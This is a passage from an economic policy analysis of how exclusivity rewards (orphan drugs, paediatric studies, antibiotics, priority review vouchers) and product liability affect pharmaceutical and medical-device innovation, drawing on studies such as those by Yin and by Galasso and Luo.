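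Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop, and ten million people a year catch the disease it treats. If each can pay $2 more than the drug costs to make, it earns at most $20 million a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, even a patent that never expired would be worth at most $200 million, a fifth of the development cost.

Expanding the market for new drugs can encourage more development than strengthening their patent protection. China negotiates lower prices for new drugs, as the United States now does, but it adds the drugs to public insurance in return, so many more patients can afford them. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared trials of the kinds of drug the policy covers with trials of vaccines, which it leaves out. It found that the policy added 0.56 trials per disease per year, despite the large price cuts. American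 companies got no comparable increase in sales, because Medicare patients already had drug coverage.

### When the length of protection matters

Extra years of exclusivity are most likely to change research when a product takes a long time to develop. A product that is ready soon after its inventor files for a patent still has most of its patent term left, so years added at the end are far away and worth little today. The cancer evidence fits this, though impatience may account for much of it.

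Longer protection also makes a difference only if copying is easy once it ends. Generic drug makers are usually ready to sell as soon as a patent expires, and many drugs still sell well then. Budish and colleagues note that in other industries, many inventions become obsolete long before their patents expire. Longer protection would also add little if the inventor can rely on secrecy, as Swiss instrument makers could.

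Finally, longer protection helps a company only if customers are able and willing to pay for the product during the extra years, because all it does is extend the time during which the company can charge them.

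## Extra exclusivity as a reward for neglected drugs and safety studies

Few customers pay more for a drug because its maker tested it on children, and people with rare or tropical diseases are often too few or too poor to repay the cost of developing a new drug. Since 1983, Congress has created several programmes that reward drug companies for this work with exclusivity or a related privilege. They differ in what a company must do to qualify and what determines the size of the reward.

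### Rare diseases

By 1982, US regulators had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered companies a tax credit for half the cost of their clinical trials. It also gave them seven years in which the FDA would not approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. At first, a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable, which was difficult and expensive, and few companies responded. In 1984 Congress let companies qualify by showing that the disease affected fewer than 200,000 Americans, which is much easier to prove.

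Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 uncommon diseases above the law's patient limit. The law raised the yearly number of new trials for rare diseases by an average of 68 percent. The increase was 182 percent in the first three years and less than half that afterwards. Most of the effect lasted for diseases closer to the limit, but most of it faded for diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, probably because companies were testing drugs they had already invented and shelved. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, explains that a tax credit makes trials cheaper but does not add to a drug's revenue, so it is a weaker incentive to develop drugs that would earn very little.

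Yin had only three years of data from before the law took effect. The estimate would be too high if companies funded rare-disease trials by dropping trials for the other uncommon diseases.

Patients seem to have benefited too. People with common diseases usually have more drugs to choose from, because a large market attracts more companies. Lichtenberg and Waldfogel found in *Does Misery Love Company* that the law weakened this link between market size and patients' welfare. Drug use and longevity increased more for conditions where patients used many orphan drugs (drugs for rare diseases). But companies may have developed more orphan drugs for the conditions where science was advancing fastest, so the law may not have caused the whole difference.

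Exclusivity probably played a small part in these results, so the 68 percent figure is mainly evidence about the tax credit. The seven years of exclusivity start when FDA approves the drug and run alongside any patent, so a drug with five years of patent life left at approval gains two years, and one with 11 years left gains almost nothing. *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs* cites research that found an average gain of 0.8 years in effective patent life. Yin left exclusivity out of the analysis because it adds so little for drugs that companies can patent.

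*Reconceiving orphan drug market exclusivity as a conditional public-law entitlement* (2026) instead calls exclusivity the most critical of the incentives. It cites the rise in orphan designations, FDA's recognition that a drug qualifies, from about 800 in 1993–2002 to about 3,600 in 2013–2022. But companies could earn seven years of exclusivity in both decades, so exclusivity alone cannot explain the increase. Congress halved the tax credit to 25 percent in 2017, and a thesis by Yang (2022), *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, associates that cut with fewer orphan drugs in development. This tentatively supports the view that the credit matters.

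### Dividing diseases to fit the rule

The 200,000-patient limit gave companies a reason to define diseases more narrowly. Suppose a disease affects 240,000 people. A company that develops a drug for all of them gets no tax credit. If it seeks approval only for the 150,000 with a severe form, it qualifies, and doctors can still prescribe the drug to the other 90,000.

Yin found signs that companies subdivided diseases to get under the law's patient limit. They seldom subdivided diseases that were already rare, but they ran more trials for subdivisions of diseases slightly above the limit. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs much more often than the number of patients with the approved condition would explain. In a 2006 paper, Yin estimated that about a quarter of the trials the law generated were for artificially divided diseases.

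The published version, Yin (2009), *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, is less critical. It attributes half of the law's apparent effect on research to subdivided diseases, but estimates that only 10 percent of that half, or about 5 percent of the total, was relabeled work that would have happened without the law. Much of the rest was research that the law caused, though for larger groups of patients than Congress intended.

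Some subdivisions also reflect real biological differences. About 5 percent of non-small cell lung cancers have a rearranged ALK gene, and *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* reports that all three drugs approved for these cancers had orphan status. These drugs would not help most other lung cancer patients, so companies did not invent the group just to get a tax credit. It's less clear that they needed special rewards to work on lung cancer.

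Orphan drugs are now among the most expensive on the market, and *Drug Price and Health Policy Knowledge Influence Prescription Behavior in Orphan Diseases* finds that they face little competition even after their exclusivity ends. In Technology Networks' *Pharma Companies Are Capitalizing on Rare Drug Incentives, Study Suggests*, the researcher Tu asks why companies should still get special advantages when they make as much money from orphan drugs as from others. A very high price can make up for having few patients, which legislators may not have expected in 1983. A researcher who wrote a 2025 review of the law for the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, told AJMC (2026) that the government should examine the economics of each drug before exempting it from price controls.

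Exclusivity can also keep a treatment from patients the first company did not serve. In 2021 a federal court ruled that FDA's approval of the drug amifampridine for adults with a rare muscle disease barred the agency from approving a competitor's version for children with it. Congress overrode that ruling in February 2026. The law firm WSGR explains that orphan exclusivity now covers only the approved use, even for drugs already on the market.

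### Studies in children

Paediatric exclusivity, which Congress introduced in 1997, is the closest precedent for rewarding safety work with extra exclusivity. Historically, only about 20 percent of drugs prescribed for children had been tested in children, according to *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*. Under the programme, FDA sends a company a written request for the studies it wants. The company can decline, but if it does the studies, its existing rights are extended by six months, as long as they have at least nine months left to run, according to *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers*.

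Companies responded strongly, carrying out more than 300 studies between 1998 and May 2008. These led to 148 changes in drug labels, the official instructions for prescribing. *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* reports that about half of the studies tested whether a drug worked, a third examined how children's bodies processed it, and a fifth evaluated safety. From 2002 to 2023, 254 drugs earned the reward, according to *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*.

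Some findings were unwelcome to the companies. Industry paid for most of the placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in children during this period. FDA pooled the data from such trials and in 2004 ordered a prominent warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young patients. A company has little commercial reason to run a study that could lead to such a warning, so it helps that the reward does not depend on a favourable result.

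Because the reward grows with the drug's sales, it can favour the less useful studies. Suppose competitors would take 80 percent of a drug's sales as soon as its protection ended, and a set of paediatric studies costs $20 million. Ignoring manufacturing costs, the company's calculation for two drugs would be:

| | Cholesterol drug, rarely given to children | Epilepsy drug, often given to children |
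|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $2 billion | $30 million |
| Sales protected by six more months | $800 million | $12 million |
| Cost of the studies | $20 million | $20 million |
| Company's gain or loss | $780 million gain | $8 million loss |

The company would study the cholesterol drug and decline the request for the epilepsy drug, even if the epilepsy studies would help a hundred times as many children.

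Real returns varied in the same way. Li and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the net return on nine drugs ranged from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of about $508 million. *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation* reports their conclusion that the programme overcompensates companies for studying blockbusters, the best-selling drugs. All nine drugs had earned the reward, so the sample leaves out drugs whose owners declined to study them because they expected a loss.

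The rule also gives companies a reason to wait. The extra six months come at the end of a drug's protection, no matter when the company does the studies. A company that could do them in year 3 or year 10 would usually prefer year 10, because by then it would know whether the drug sells well and would have had seven more years to use the money for something else. Meanwhile, doctors prescribe the drug to children without the results. A larger reward for early studies would reduce this problem.

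Companies sometimes earn the extra exclusivity for studies they have to do anyway. Since 2003, FDA has been able to require paediatric studies of many new drugs, and a required study can still earn the six months if FDA has also issued a written request for it. Public money also supports some of the research. Makers of some cancer drugs contracted with the Children's Oncology Group, a nonprofit network supported by the US National Cancer Institute, to run the trials that earned them exclusivity.

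### Antibiotics

Bacteria are becoming resistant to existing antibiotics, but new ones earn little. Patients take them for days rather than years, and hospitals save them for infections that older antibiotics can't cure. According to *A Comparative Assessment of Approvals and Discontinuations of Systemic Antibiotics*, Congress first tried to encourage antibiotic development in 1997, when it made antibiotics eligible for the same exclusivity and patent extensions as other drugs. In 2012 it passed the Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act, which gives qualifying antibiotics and antifungals faster review and five more years of regulatory exclusivity.

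This brings a new drug's usual five years of regulatory exclusivity to ten. But because the ten years run alongside the patent, a drug with at least ten years of patent life left gains nothing, as *The future of antibiotics* points out. If *P* is the number of years of patent life left when FDA approves the drug, the number of extra protected years is:

10 − (the larger of 5 and *P*), or zero if *P* is more than 10

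A drug with 12 years left on its patent gains no extra exclusivity, one with eight years left gains two years, and one with three years left gains the full five. The law therefore most benefits old compounds whose patents have nearly expired. Reviving them can be useful, but it is unlikely to produce the new kinds of antibiotic that would best overcome resistance. According to the review *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (2026), a drug must be able to treat serious infections caused by resistant or other listed germs to qualify, but it doesn't have to work in a new way.

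Even the full five years are worth little for a drug with small sales. Suppose an antibiotic earns a profit of $20 million a year, and the law protects that profit in years 6 to 10 after approval. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the extra years are worth $47 million on the day of approval. They are worth much less when the company decides whether to start development, perhaps a decade earlier. For a drug that earns $1 billion a year, the same five years would be worth over $2.3 billion. The extra protection is worth nothing if the antibiotic sells so little that no generic company would copy it.

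*Challenges and opportunities for incentivising antibiotic research and development in Europe* concludes that the evidence so far shows no significant influence of the law on antibiotic research. The calculation would predict this result.

### Vouchers that companies can sell

A priority review voucher rewards a company for developing a drug, regardless of how well that drug sells. Congress created the vouchers in 2007 for drugs against tropical diseases and extended them to rare childhood diseases in 2012. A company that wins approval for such a drug receives a voucher that gets another drug reviewed by the FDA in about six months instead of ten. It can use the voucher or sell it.

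If a drug will earn $600 million a year until its patent expires, launching it four months sooner adds about $200 million in sales. Ridley (2017), in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher*, reports that the first four vouchers sold for an average of $200 million. Later ones sold for about half as much, but prices have recovered. Denali Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $195 million in 2026, according to RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*, and Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell another, granted that September, for $190 million. The price depends partly on how many other vouchers are for sale, so a company starting a ten-year project cannot know what its reward will be worth.

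The tropical-disease vouchers have mostly rewarded companies for taking existing drugs to FDA. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) examined all 14 vouchers that FDA awarded from 2007 to 2024. About half went to products that countries affected by the disease had already approved or used. Benznidazole, a treatment for Chagas disease, had been on sale since 1971 when FDA approved it in 2017. Some products approved first in the United States were not entirely new either. The cholera vaccine Vaxchora, for instance, is a reformulated version of a vaccine licensed in Europe in the 1990s.

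Miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, shows that the reward can go to a company that did little of the research. A World Health Organization programme and a German company began developing it for the disease in 1995, and India approved it in 2002. Paladin Labs bought the drug for $8.5 million in 2008. Paladin's successor, Knight Therapeutics, submitted existing studies to the FDA, won approval in 2014 and sold the voucher it received for $125 million. A course of treatment costs about $48,000 in the United States and $1.33 in Pakistan, and shortages have been frequent.

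FDA approval of an old drug can still help American patients, though few benefited from the approval of benznidazole, which treats Chagas disease. About 300,000 people in the United States have the disease, but the number who obtained the drug rose only from fewer than five a month to 13. Bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug that also earned a voucher, did far more good, with about 800,000 courses of treatment delivered in more than 150 countries. Its developers also had money from the Gates Foundation and the US government, so it is hard to say how much the voucher contributed.

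NORD (2025), an organisation for patients with rare diseases, counts 63 vouchers for drugs against 47 rare childhood diseases, 43 of which had no earlier treatment. The vouchers therefore went to useful drugs, but this does not establish that companies developed those drugs because of the vouchers. A 2019 study in Health Affairs by Hwang and colleagues found no change in the rate at which new drugs for rare childhood diseases entered clinical trials. More drugs did progress from the first stage of trials to the second, so the vouchers may have helped companies continue projects they had already started.

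The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, interviewed seven companies for a 2020 report. All seven said vouchers had influenced which drugs they chose to develop, but only one called them pivotal. Companies that benefit from a programme have reason to praise it, so the interviews are modest evidence that vouchers affect drug development.

The childhood-disease programme lapsed in December 2024. Congress revived it in February 2026, and it now runs until September 2029 (Fierce Pharma, *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*, 2026). GAO must study whether the vouchers work (Akin, *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*, 2026). Its deadline is five years after the law passed, so the results could arrive more than a year after the programme next expires. FDA also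 ran a scheme of commissioner's vouchers, which it suspended in November 2026. Experts had consistently questioned how FDA chose the winners (Barrie, *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*, 2026).

### Exclusivity that companies can sell

A voucher could give its holder longer exclusivity instead of a faster review. In 2023 the European Commission proposed letting the developer of an important new antibiotic add a year of protection to any drug, or sell that right to another company. This would solve the GAIN Act's main problem, because the reward would no longer depend on sales of the antibiotic.

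The drawback is that patients and insurers would pay more for the longer protection of other drugs than the antibiotic developers receive. Suppose three vouchers are for sale, and an extra year of exclusivity is worth $900 million, $700 million, $500 million and $400 million to the owners of four different drugs. The developers can't sell all three vouchers at one price above $500 million, because only two owners would buy. If the price is $450 million, the developers receive $1.35 billion. Patients and insurers pay at least $2.1 billion extra, and the owners of the three drugs keep the difference.

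### New research and its cost

The four programmes can be compared by how much new research they caused and who paid for it:

| Programme | Evidence of new research | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan Drug Act | Strong for the more common rare diseases, weaker for the rarest | Taxpayers, and buyers of orphan drugs |
| Paediatric exclusivity | Many new studies, but companies had to do some of them anyway | Buyers of the drug, most of them often adults |
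| GAIN Act | Little or none | Buyers of the few antibiotics that gain protected years |
| Priority review vouchers | Little for tropical diseases, mixed for childhood diseases | Other applicants if FDA moves staff, and buyers of the drug that gets the faster review |

A reward can be fairly cheap even if much of the work it pays for would have happened anyway. If the Orphan Drug Act increased the number of trials by 68 percent, then 100 of every 168 trials eligible for its tax credit, about 60 percent, would have happened without it. But the credit covered only half the cost of each trial. If each trial cost $1 million, the government would pay $84 million in credits and get 68 additional trials, at about $1.24 million each. That is about 24 percent more than paying for the additional trials directly, which would require the government to know which trials they were.

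Paediatric exclusivity can instead pay far more for research than the research costs. In the cholesterol drug example, buyers pay up to $800 million for $20 million of research, even if the company would never have done the studies otherwise. Because this cost isn't a separate item in the government's budget, it is harder to notice and the law is easier to pass.

A generous calculation would credit the tropical-disease voucher programme with all seven products that had no clear record of earlier use in affected countries. At $100 million each, the 14 vouchers were worth $1.4 billion, or $200 million for each of the seven products. The real cost per product is probably higher, since companies might have developed some of them anyway. Buyers don't bear all of this cost, because patients also get another drug four months sooner. But FDA's reviewers have to work faster on a drug that would not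 normally qualify for priority.

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Goh and colleagues propose giving tropical-disease vouchers only to companies that register their drugs in affected countries and price them fairly. Congress could also cap the paediatric reward at a multiple of what the studies cost. If the cap were five times the cost, the owner of the cholesterol drug would receive $100 million, still ample reason to do the studies. The cap wouldn't help with the epilepsy drug, whose owner would still lose $8 million. Getting that drug studied would take a direct payment, a legal requirement, or a reward that doesn't depend on the drug's own sales.

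## How liability changed medical-device innovation

Liability can lead companies to look for safer designs or drive them out of risky products, and we can't tell from theory alone which happens more often. Most of the evidence comes from medical devices. According to Galasso and Luo, drugs and devices accounted for 55 percent of the federal product liability cases pending in the United States between 2015 and 2020. Device makers also leave a public record of patents, FDA applications and accident reports. But the earliest large study looked at manufacturing in general.

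### Insurance costs and research spending

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) uses liability insurance costs to measure how much liability large American manufacturers expected in the 1980s. It estimates that average liability costs raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 percent, for example from 4 percent to 4.6 percent.

The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. This fits the idea that liability caused the extra spending, because courts were paying more attention to defective designs, and companies need product research to improve their designs.

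At very high levels of liability, the effect on innovation became negative. In a 2012 retrospective on this work for the Cato Institute, Viscusi wrote that a company facing such costs often does best to withdraw a product or never launch it.

The study's main weakness is that it compares companies with one another instead of following a change in the law. In earlier work, Viscusi and Moore found that industries with many patents and rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales. Viscusi takes this as a sign that courts dislike new technology. But if new products attract lawsuits, companies that do more research will have higher liability costs even if liability has no effect on their research. Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate here. The negative effect at the highest liability costs is harder to explain this way, since lawsuits that follow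 new products should produce a positive link between research and liability costs at every level.

### Why doctors' liability matters to inventors

Many states cap what injured people can win for pain and suffering, as opposed to medical bills and lost wages. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) tracked medical-device patents by state from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states changed their caps. They found that inventors in a state applied for about 14 percent fewer device patents when a cap was in force. The median state without a cap had 28 device patents a year, so a cap would mean about four fewer.

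Galasso and Luo think the caps affected innovation mainly through doctors, who buy some devices partly to avoid malpractice suits. Suppose a monitor costs a surgical practice $50,000 a year. The practice values the benefit to patients at $25,000 and expects the monitor to prevent $40,000 in malpractice costs, so it buys the monitor. If a cap halves malpractice costs, the monitor is worth only $45,000 to the practice, so the inventor loses a customer.

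Caps have the opposite effect on devices that help patients but carry new risks. Suppose another device costs the same and brings $90,000 in benefits, but adds $50,000 in malpractice costs. The practice won't buy it, because it is worth only $40,000 after those costs. If a cap halves the malpractice costs, the device is worth $65,000 and the practice buys it. The fall in patenting suggests that, on average, liability increased demand for protective devices more than it reduced demand for risky ones.

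The differences between medical fields support this explanation. Patenting fell sharply in surgery and orthopaedics, where practitioners had about a 20 percent chance of facing a malpractice claim each year, but showed no clear change in dentistry and optics, where the chance was less than 3 percent. The caps also had no visible effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so a general decline in the states with caps is an unlikely explanation. When Texas and Ohio removed their caps, device patenting there rose compared with similar states.

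Where the caps reduced patenting, the decline took five or six years to become large, a plausible lag for research projects. The decline was mostly in patents of middling to fairly high quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. The caps had no clear effect on the least-cited or most-cited fifth of patents.

The reason the effect was so local is less clear. Galasso and Luo found almost no effect from other states' caps, even though device makers sell across the country and a cap in one large state should discourage inventors everywhere. They point out that practising doctors help invent about a fifth of medical devices and respond directly to the law where they work. The estimated fall was twice as large for doctors' patents as for others. But doctors' patents are only a fifth of the total, so they would account for roughly a third of the fall. The rest needs another explanation,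 such as inventors' contact with local doctors.

Most of the caps also applied to injury claims in general, so they may have reduced device makers' liability as well as doctors'. Galasso and Luo argue that federal law already protected device makers from state claims, but they explain in later work that the extent of this protection was unclear until 2008 and that most devices never had it, which weakens their argument. The evidence that less liability led to less patenting is therefore stronger than the evidence that doctors' purchases were the reason.

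The study also counts all medical-device patents, whether or not they concern safety, and fewer patents do not necessarily mean more accidents. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, whom Viscusi cites, attribute 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding road deaths, to caps and other limits on liability. Their result covers many kinds of accidents and is only weak evidence about devices, but it is a reason not to assume that the drop in device patents led to more deaths.

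### Publicity after the CT-scanner overdoses

Buyers can start to demand safety without a change in the law. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. It had reconfigured the scanner to give doctors a better view of blood flow. The New York Times published more than 20 articles on this and other radiation accidents over the next two years.

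Galasso and Luo used the episode in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), a study of inventions that make accidents less likely or less severe. They compared patents on radiation safety with patents on other features of the same kinds of machine, such as image quality. They report in their Brookings article, *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, that average patent applications in radiation safety more than doubled between 2005–09 and 2010–15, relative to the other features.

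After the accidents, manufacturers added dose displays and warnings to prevent a repeat of the hospital's mistake. They also revived an old method of constructing images that could cut doses by as much as 80 to 90 percent. The industry had shelved it because it needed much more computing and produced images that radiologists found unfamiliar. Before the accidents, hospitals had mainly wanted sharper images and faster scans, and surveys showed that doctors underestimated how much radiation their patients received.

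Publicity seems to have changed what hospitals wanted, and manufacturers responded. The number of new products rose, although the publicity could have reduced demand for all scanners, as Galasso and Luo note in a column for VoxEU.

Manufacturers' liability probably played a smaller part. The FDA concluded in 2010 that the scanners met its rules, and the courts cleared the manufacturers because the hospitals had set up the machines incorrectly. But the manufacturers could not have been sure of this in 2009, and the hospitals still had reason to fear lawsuits. In *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (2023), Galasso and Luo point out that a low-dose scanner lowers a hospital's legal risk, so the hospital is willing to pay more for it. Some of the new demand for safety may therefore have come from liability.

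Pressure from the regulator is another possible cause. The *Online Appendices* (2020) to the study show that the FDA began taking much longer to approve radiation devices than other devices. Slower approval wouldn't by itself lead to more products, but closer scrutiny may have encouraged companies to add safety features. The doubling of patents is good evidence that companies can redirect research quickly after well-publicised accidents, but it can't show how much of the change publicity would have caused without a regulator or courts.

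Publicity also does little to encourage safety features that customers dislike. Childproof medicine containers can protect a drug company in court, but many older people struggle to open them. Software that stops staff from using a machine until it passes a series of checks may reduce accidents but slow down a clinic. Galasso and Luo call such inventions defensive, because their main value to the company is protection from lawsuits. Without liability or regulation, a company would have little reason to develop them.

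### The suppliers who stopped selling

Liability did the most damage when it reached companies that only supplied materials. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits in 44 states against DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer. DuPont had to defend itself even though American courts generally don't hold suppliers responsible unless the material itself is defective or the supplier helped design the product.

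DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants but did not change its policy for non-implant devices. Other large suppliers also withdrew as similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants spread. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of polymer suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The rest wanted buyers to promise to cover any legal losses and to prove they had the insurance or assets to do so. The shortage affected products as different as sutures, pacemakers and heart valves.

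A polymer supplier can have good reason to stop selling to implant makers even if it expects to win every lawsuit. Suppose it earns $500,000 a year from those sales and expects to spend $3 million a year on lawyers. Stopping would save it $2.5 million a year. The implant makers might earn $200 million a year from products that need the polymer, so they could easily afford a price that covered the supplier's legal costs.

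In Tsoy's model of AI suppliers, higher fees solve this kind of problem. But the implant makers' suppliers sold to many industries and couldn't easily tell which implant makers were safe, so they couldn't charge the risky ones more. They also couldn't rely on a small company's promise to cover their legal losses if the same lawsuits would bankrupt it. Leaving the whole market was simpler, although it also hurt implant makers with safe products and plenty of money.

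In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared implants with other medical devices, whose makers could still buy the materials. After 1990, implant patenting was about 35 percent lower than if it had kept pace with patenting of other devices. Applications to sell new implants also fell steeply. The suppliers' patenting on polymers didn't change significantly, probably because implants were such a small part of their business.

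This is the clearest case of liability discouraging innovation, but implants faced other problems in the early 1990s. Patients may have lost confidence in them, implant makers had reason to fear lawsuits themselves, and the FDA banned the cosmetic use of silicone breast implants in 1992. Galasso and Luo tested for such explanations and still attribute the fall mainly to the suppliers' withdrawal. Some of the lost implants would have been harmful, so the 35 percent figure overstates what patients lost.

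Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets suppliers of implant materials and parts get out of lawsuits early, unless they also made or sold the implant or their materials failed to meet the agreed specifications. Courts already protected most suppliers in the end, so the Act mainly saved them years of legal costs and uncertainty.

The evidence that the withdrawals did harm is much stronger than the evidence that the Act remedied it. The 35 percent figure measures the damage from the withdrawals, not whether the Act brought suppliers back. Even a recovery in implant patents after 1998 wouldn't prove that the Act worked, because implant makers could have found other materials and suppliers in the preceding eight years.

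### Lawsuits against the device makers themselves

Most liability falls on the company that made the product. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020 across 2,089 narrow product categories, such as pulmonary valves. They looked at mass litigation, in which federal courts group many patients' claims about the same device. Sixteen of the companies faced such litigation, which covered 28 categories and more than 215,000 patients' cases.

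In a year without litigation, these companies had a 37 percent chance of applying to the FDA to sell a new product in the affected category. During litigation, the chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. For competitors in the same category, it fell by about 6 points. The sued companies didn't cut back in neighbouring categories, and they launched slightly more products in more distant parts of the same medical specialty.

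Applications fell soon after litigation began, stayed low until it ended, whether that took four years or ten, and recovered by about the second year afterward. Companies seem to have been waiting for the cases to end, perhaps because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a redesign as evidence against the old product. If they had only needed time to develop something safer, new products should have started to appear during the longer cases. Since litigation typically lasts about seven years, faster courts could bring safer products to patients sooner.

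The companies continued their research in the meantime. Their patenting in the affected technologies didn't slow and may have increased, although this result is less certain because Galasso and Luo had to match product categories to patent classes by hand.

### Two tests of cause and effect

Bad publicity about a device could both attract lawsuits and reduce demand for a successor, so applications might have fallen even without the lawsuits. When Galasso and Luo compared only very similar devices made by the same company in the same year, the estimated fall shrank to about 10 points and was only weakly significant. They therefore looked for changes in litigation that had little to do with the devices.

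The FDA usually publishes reports of device accidents, and plaintiffs' lawyers search them for possible cases. But from 1999 to 2019, to save its staff work, it let some manufacturers file summary reports that it didn't publish. These reports covered 5.8 million accidents and malfunctions, and even a former head of the FDA said he hadn't known about the programme.

An extra thousand public reports on a company's devices in a category was associated with a 0.4-percentage-point higher chance of litigation, about as large as the average chance, while hidden reports made no difference. Two devices with equally bad records could therefore face different risks of litigation, depending on how many of the reports were public. Galasso and Luo used this difference to estimate the effect of lawsuits and again found that they reduced new applications.

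The other test used the Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients generally can't sue under state law over features of a device that the FDA has examined in premarket approval, its strictest review. The ruling didn't protect most devices, because they take an easier route that requires the manufacturer to show only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. After 2008, the chance of litigation fell by about 3 percentage points for the strictly reviewed devices, relative to other devices with many accident reports. The results imply that the chance of a new application rose by roughly 4 points on the same comparison.

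These tests support the direction of the effect but not its size. Using the hidden reports, the estimated drop in the chance of an application due to litigation is 109 percentage points in one version and 353 in another. Using the ruling, it is 141. All three are impossible, because a probability can't fall by more than 100 points. Even the low end of the margin of error, about 30 points for both the ruling and the smaller hidden-report estimate, is twice the main estimate.

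The hidden reports may also have affected innovation for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, Kao and Cunningham (2026) found that innovation fell by 17 percent in the affected markets after the FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the reports, mainly because companies reacted to what they learned about competitors' products. If publishing accident reports discourages new products by itself, a test that attributes the whole difference to lawsuits will exaggerate their effect. The effect of the ruling is also hard to isolate, because it reduced the risk of future lawsuits as well as the number of current ones, and the 2008 financial crisis may have affected expensive, strictly reviewed devices differently from others.

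### How much safer the later devices were

Galasso and Luo also checked whether devices introduced during and after litigation had better safety records than the same company's earlier devices in the same category. Converted into percentages, their estimates are very large:

| Measure | During litigation | After litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Later accident and malfunction reports | about 60% fewer | about 92% fewer |
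| Later reports of injury or death | about 75% fewer | about 98% fewer |
| Injuries and deaths as a share of reports | 21 points lower | 47 points lower |
| Chance of a safety patent in a given year | 3.1 points higher | No clear change |
| Safety patents as a share of all patents | 1.7 points higher | No clear change |

The estimates don't show that litigation made devices 98 percent safer, because nobody knows how many of each device doctors used. If doctors use a device less because its reputation is damaged, it will have fewer accidents even if it is no safer. The estimates are also imprecise. For example, the 60 percent fall has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 to 82 percent.

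The share of reports that involve injury or death is more useful, because lower sales alone shouldn't change it. It could still fall if doctors stopped using the device on their sickest patients, or if companies reported more minor malfunctions. The second is less likely, because the total number of reports also fell.

The patent results don't rely on the incomplete sales data, and they are much smaller. Galasso and Luo classified a patent as safety-related if its title or summary contained words such as "safe", "failure" or "error". About 6.6 percent of the companies' device patents qualified, so an increase of 1.7 percentage points raised that share by roughly a quarter. This was a noticeable change in the direction of research, though it ended with the litigation. The devices may have stayed safer because later models kept using the inventions. Kao and Cunningham similarly found that after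 the FDA released the hidden reports, companies introduced safer and better devices, but ones that differed less from earlier models.

### Who pays, and what they stand to lose

The results look contradictory if liability is a single quantity that either helps or harms innovation. They fit together better when sorted by who faced it:

| Who faced liability | Could they reduce the risk? | Profit at stake | Response |
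|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers with moderate liability costs | Yes, by redesigning products | Their main business | More product research |
| Doctors | Yes, by choosing safer devices | Their practice | More demand for protective devices |
| Device makers in mass litigation | Yes, by redesigning products | Large | Delayed launches, more safety research |
| Polymer suppliers | Hardly | Very small | Left the market |

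Timing explains part of the difference. A company that might be sued has reason to make its next product safer, but once it is sued, it has reason to delay that product. Galasso and Luo stress that research can therefore increase overall despite a slowdown during litigation.

Comparing DuPont with the device makers suggests that a company's decision to leave a market depends on profit as well as the amount of litigation. DuPont left after about 600 lawsuits in total. The device makers in mass litigation faced an average of about 900 new cases a year in each affected category, yet they were no more likely to abandon that category. They had valuable products to protect and could redesign them. By then, courts were also used to handling such cases in bulk, which may have made each one cheaper to defend.

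There is reasonably good evidence that moderate liability encourages safer designs when it falls on those who can reduce the risk, because studies using different methods find effects in the same direction. The evidence that heavy liability drives out parties with little to gain comes mainly from the implant suppliers. Unlike the device makers, DuPont had little profit at stake and little control over the design, so the episode can't show which mattered more. No study here identifies the point at which liability becomes too heavy.

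Viscusi is more pessimistic and concludes, from the same evidence of a positive effect at low liability and a negative one at high liability, that American courts have often held back useful new products, partly because large awards are so unpredictable. Viscusi adds that even where liability leads to more research, customers may not value the extra safety as much as it costs. Galasso and Luo's results answer the first complaint better than the second, because they show that research continued but don't measure what the added safety was worth to patients.

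The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Galasso and Luo wrote four of the five main studies, all on American medical devices. In every case, injured patients could usually find out which device had harmed them and who had made it. Liability would give companies less reason to do safety research if victims couldn't trace the harm to a product.

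## What liability shields did in other industries

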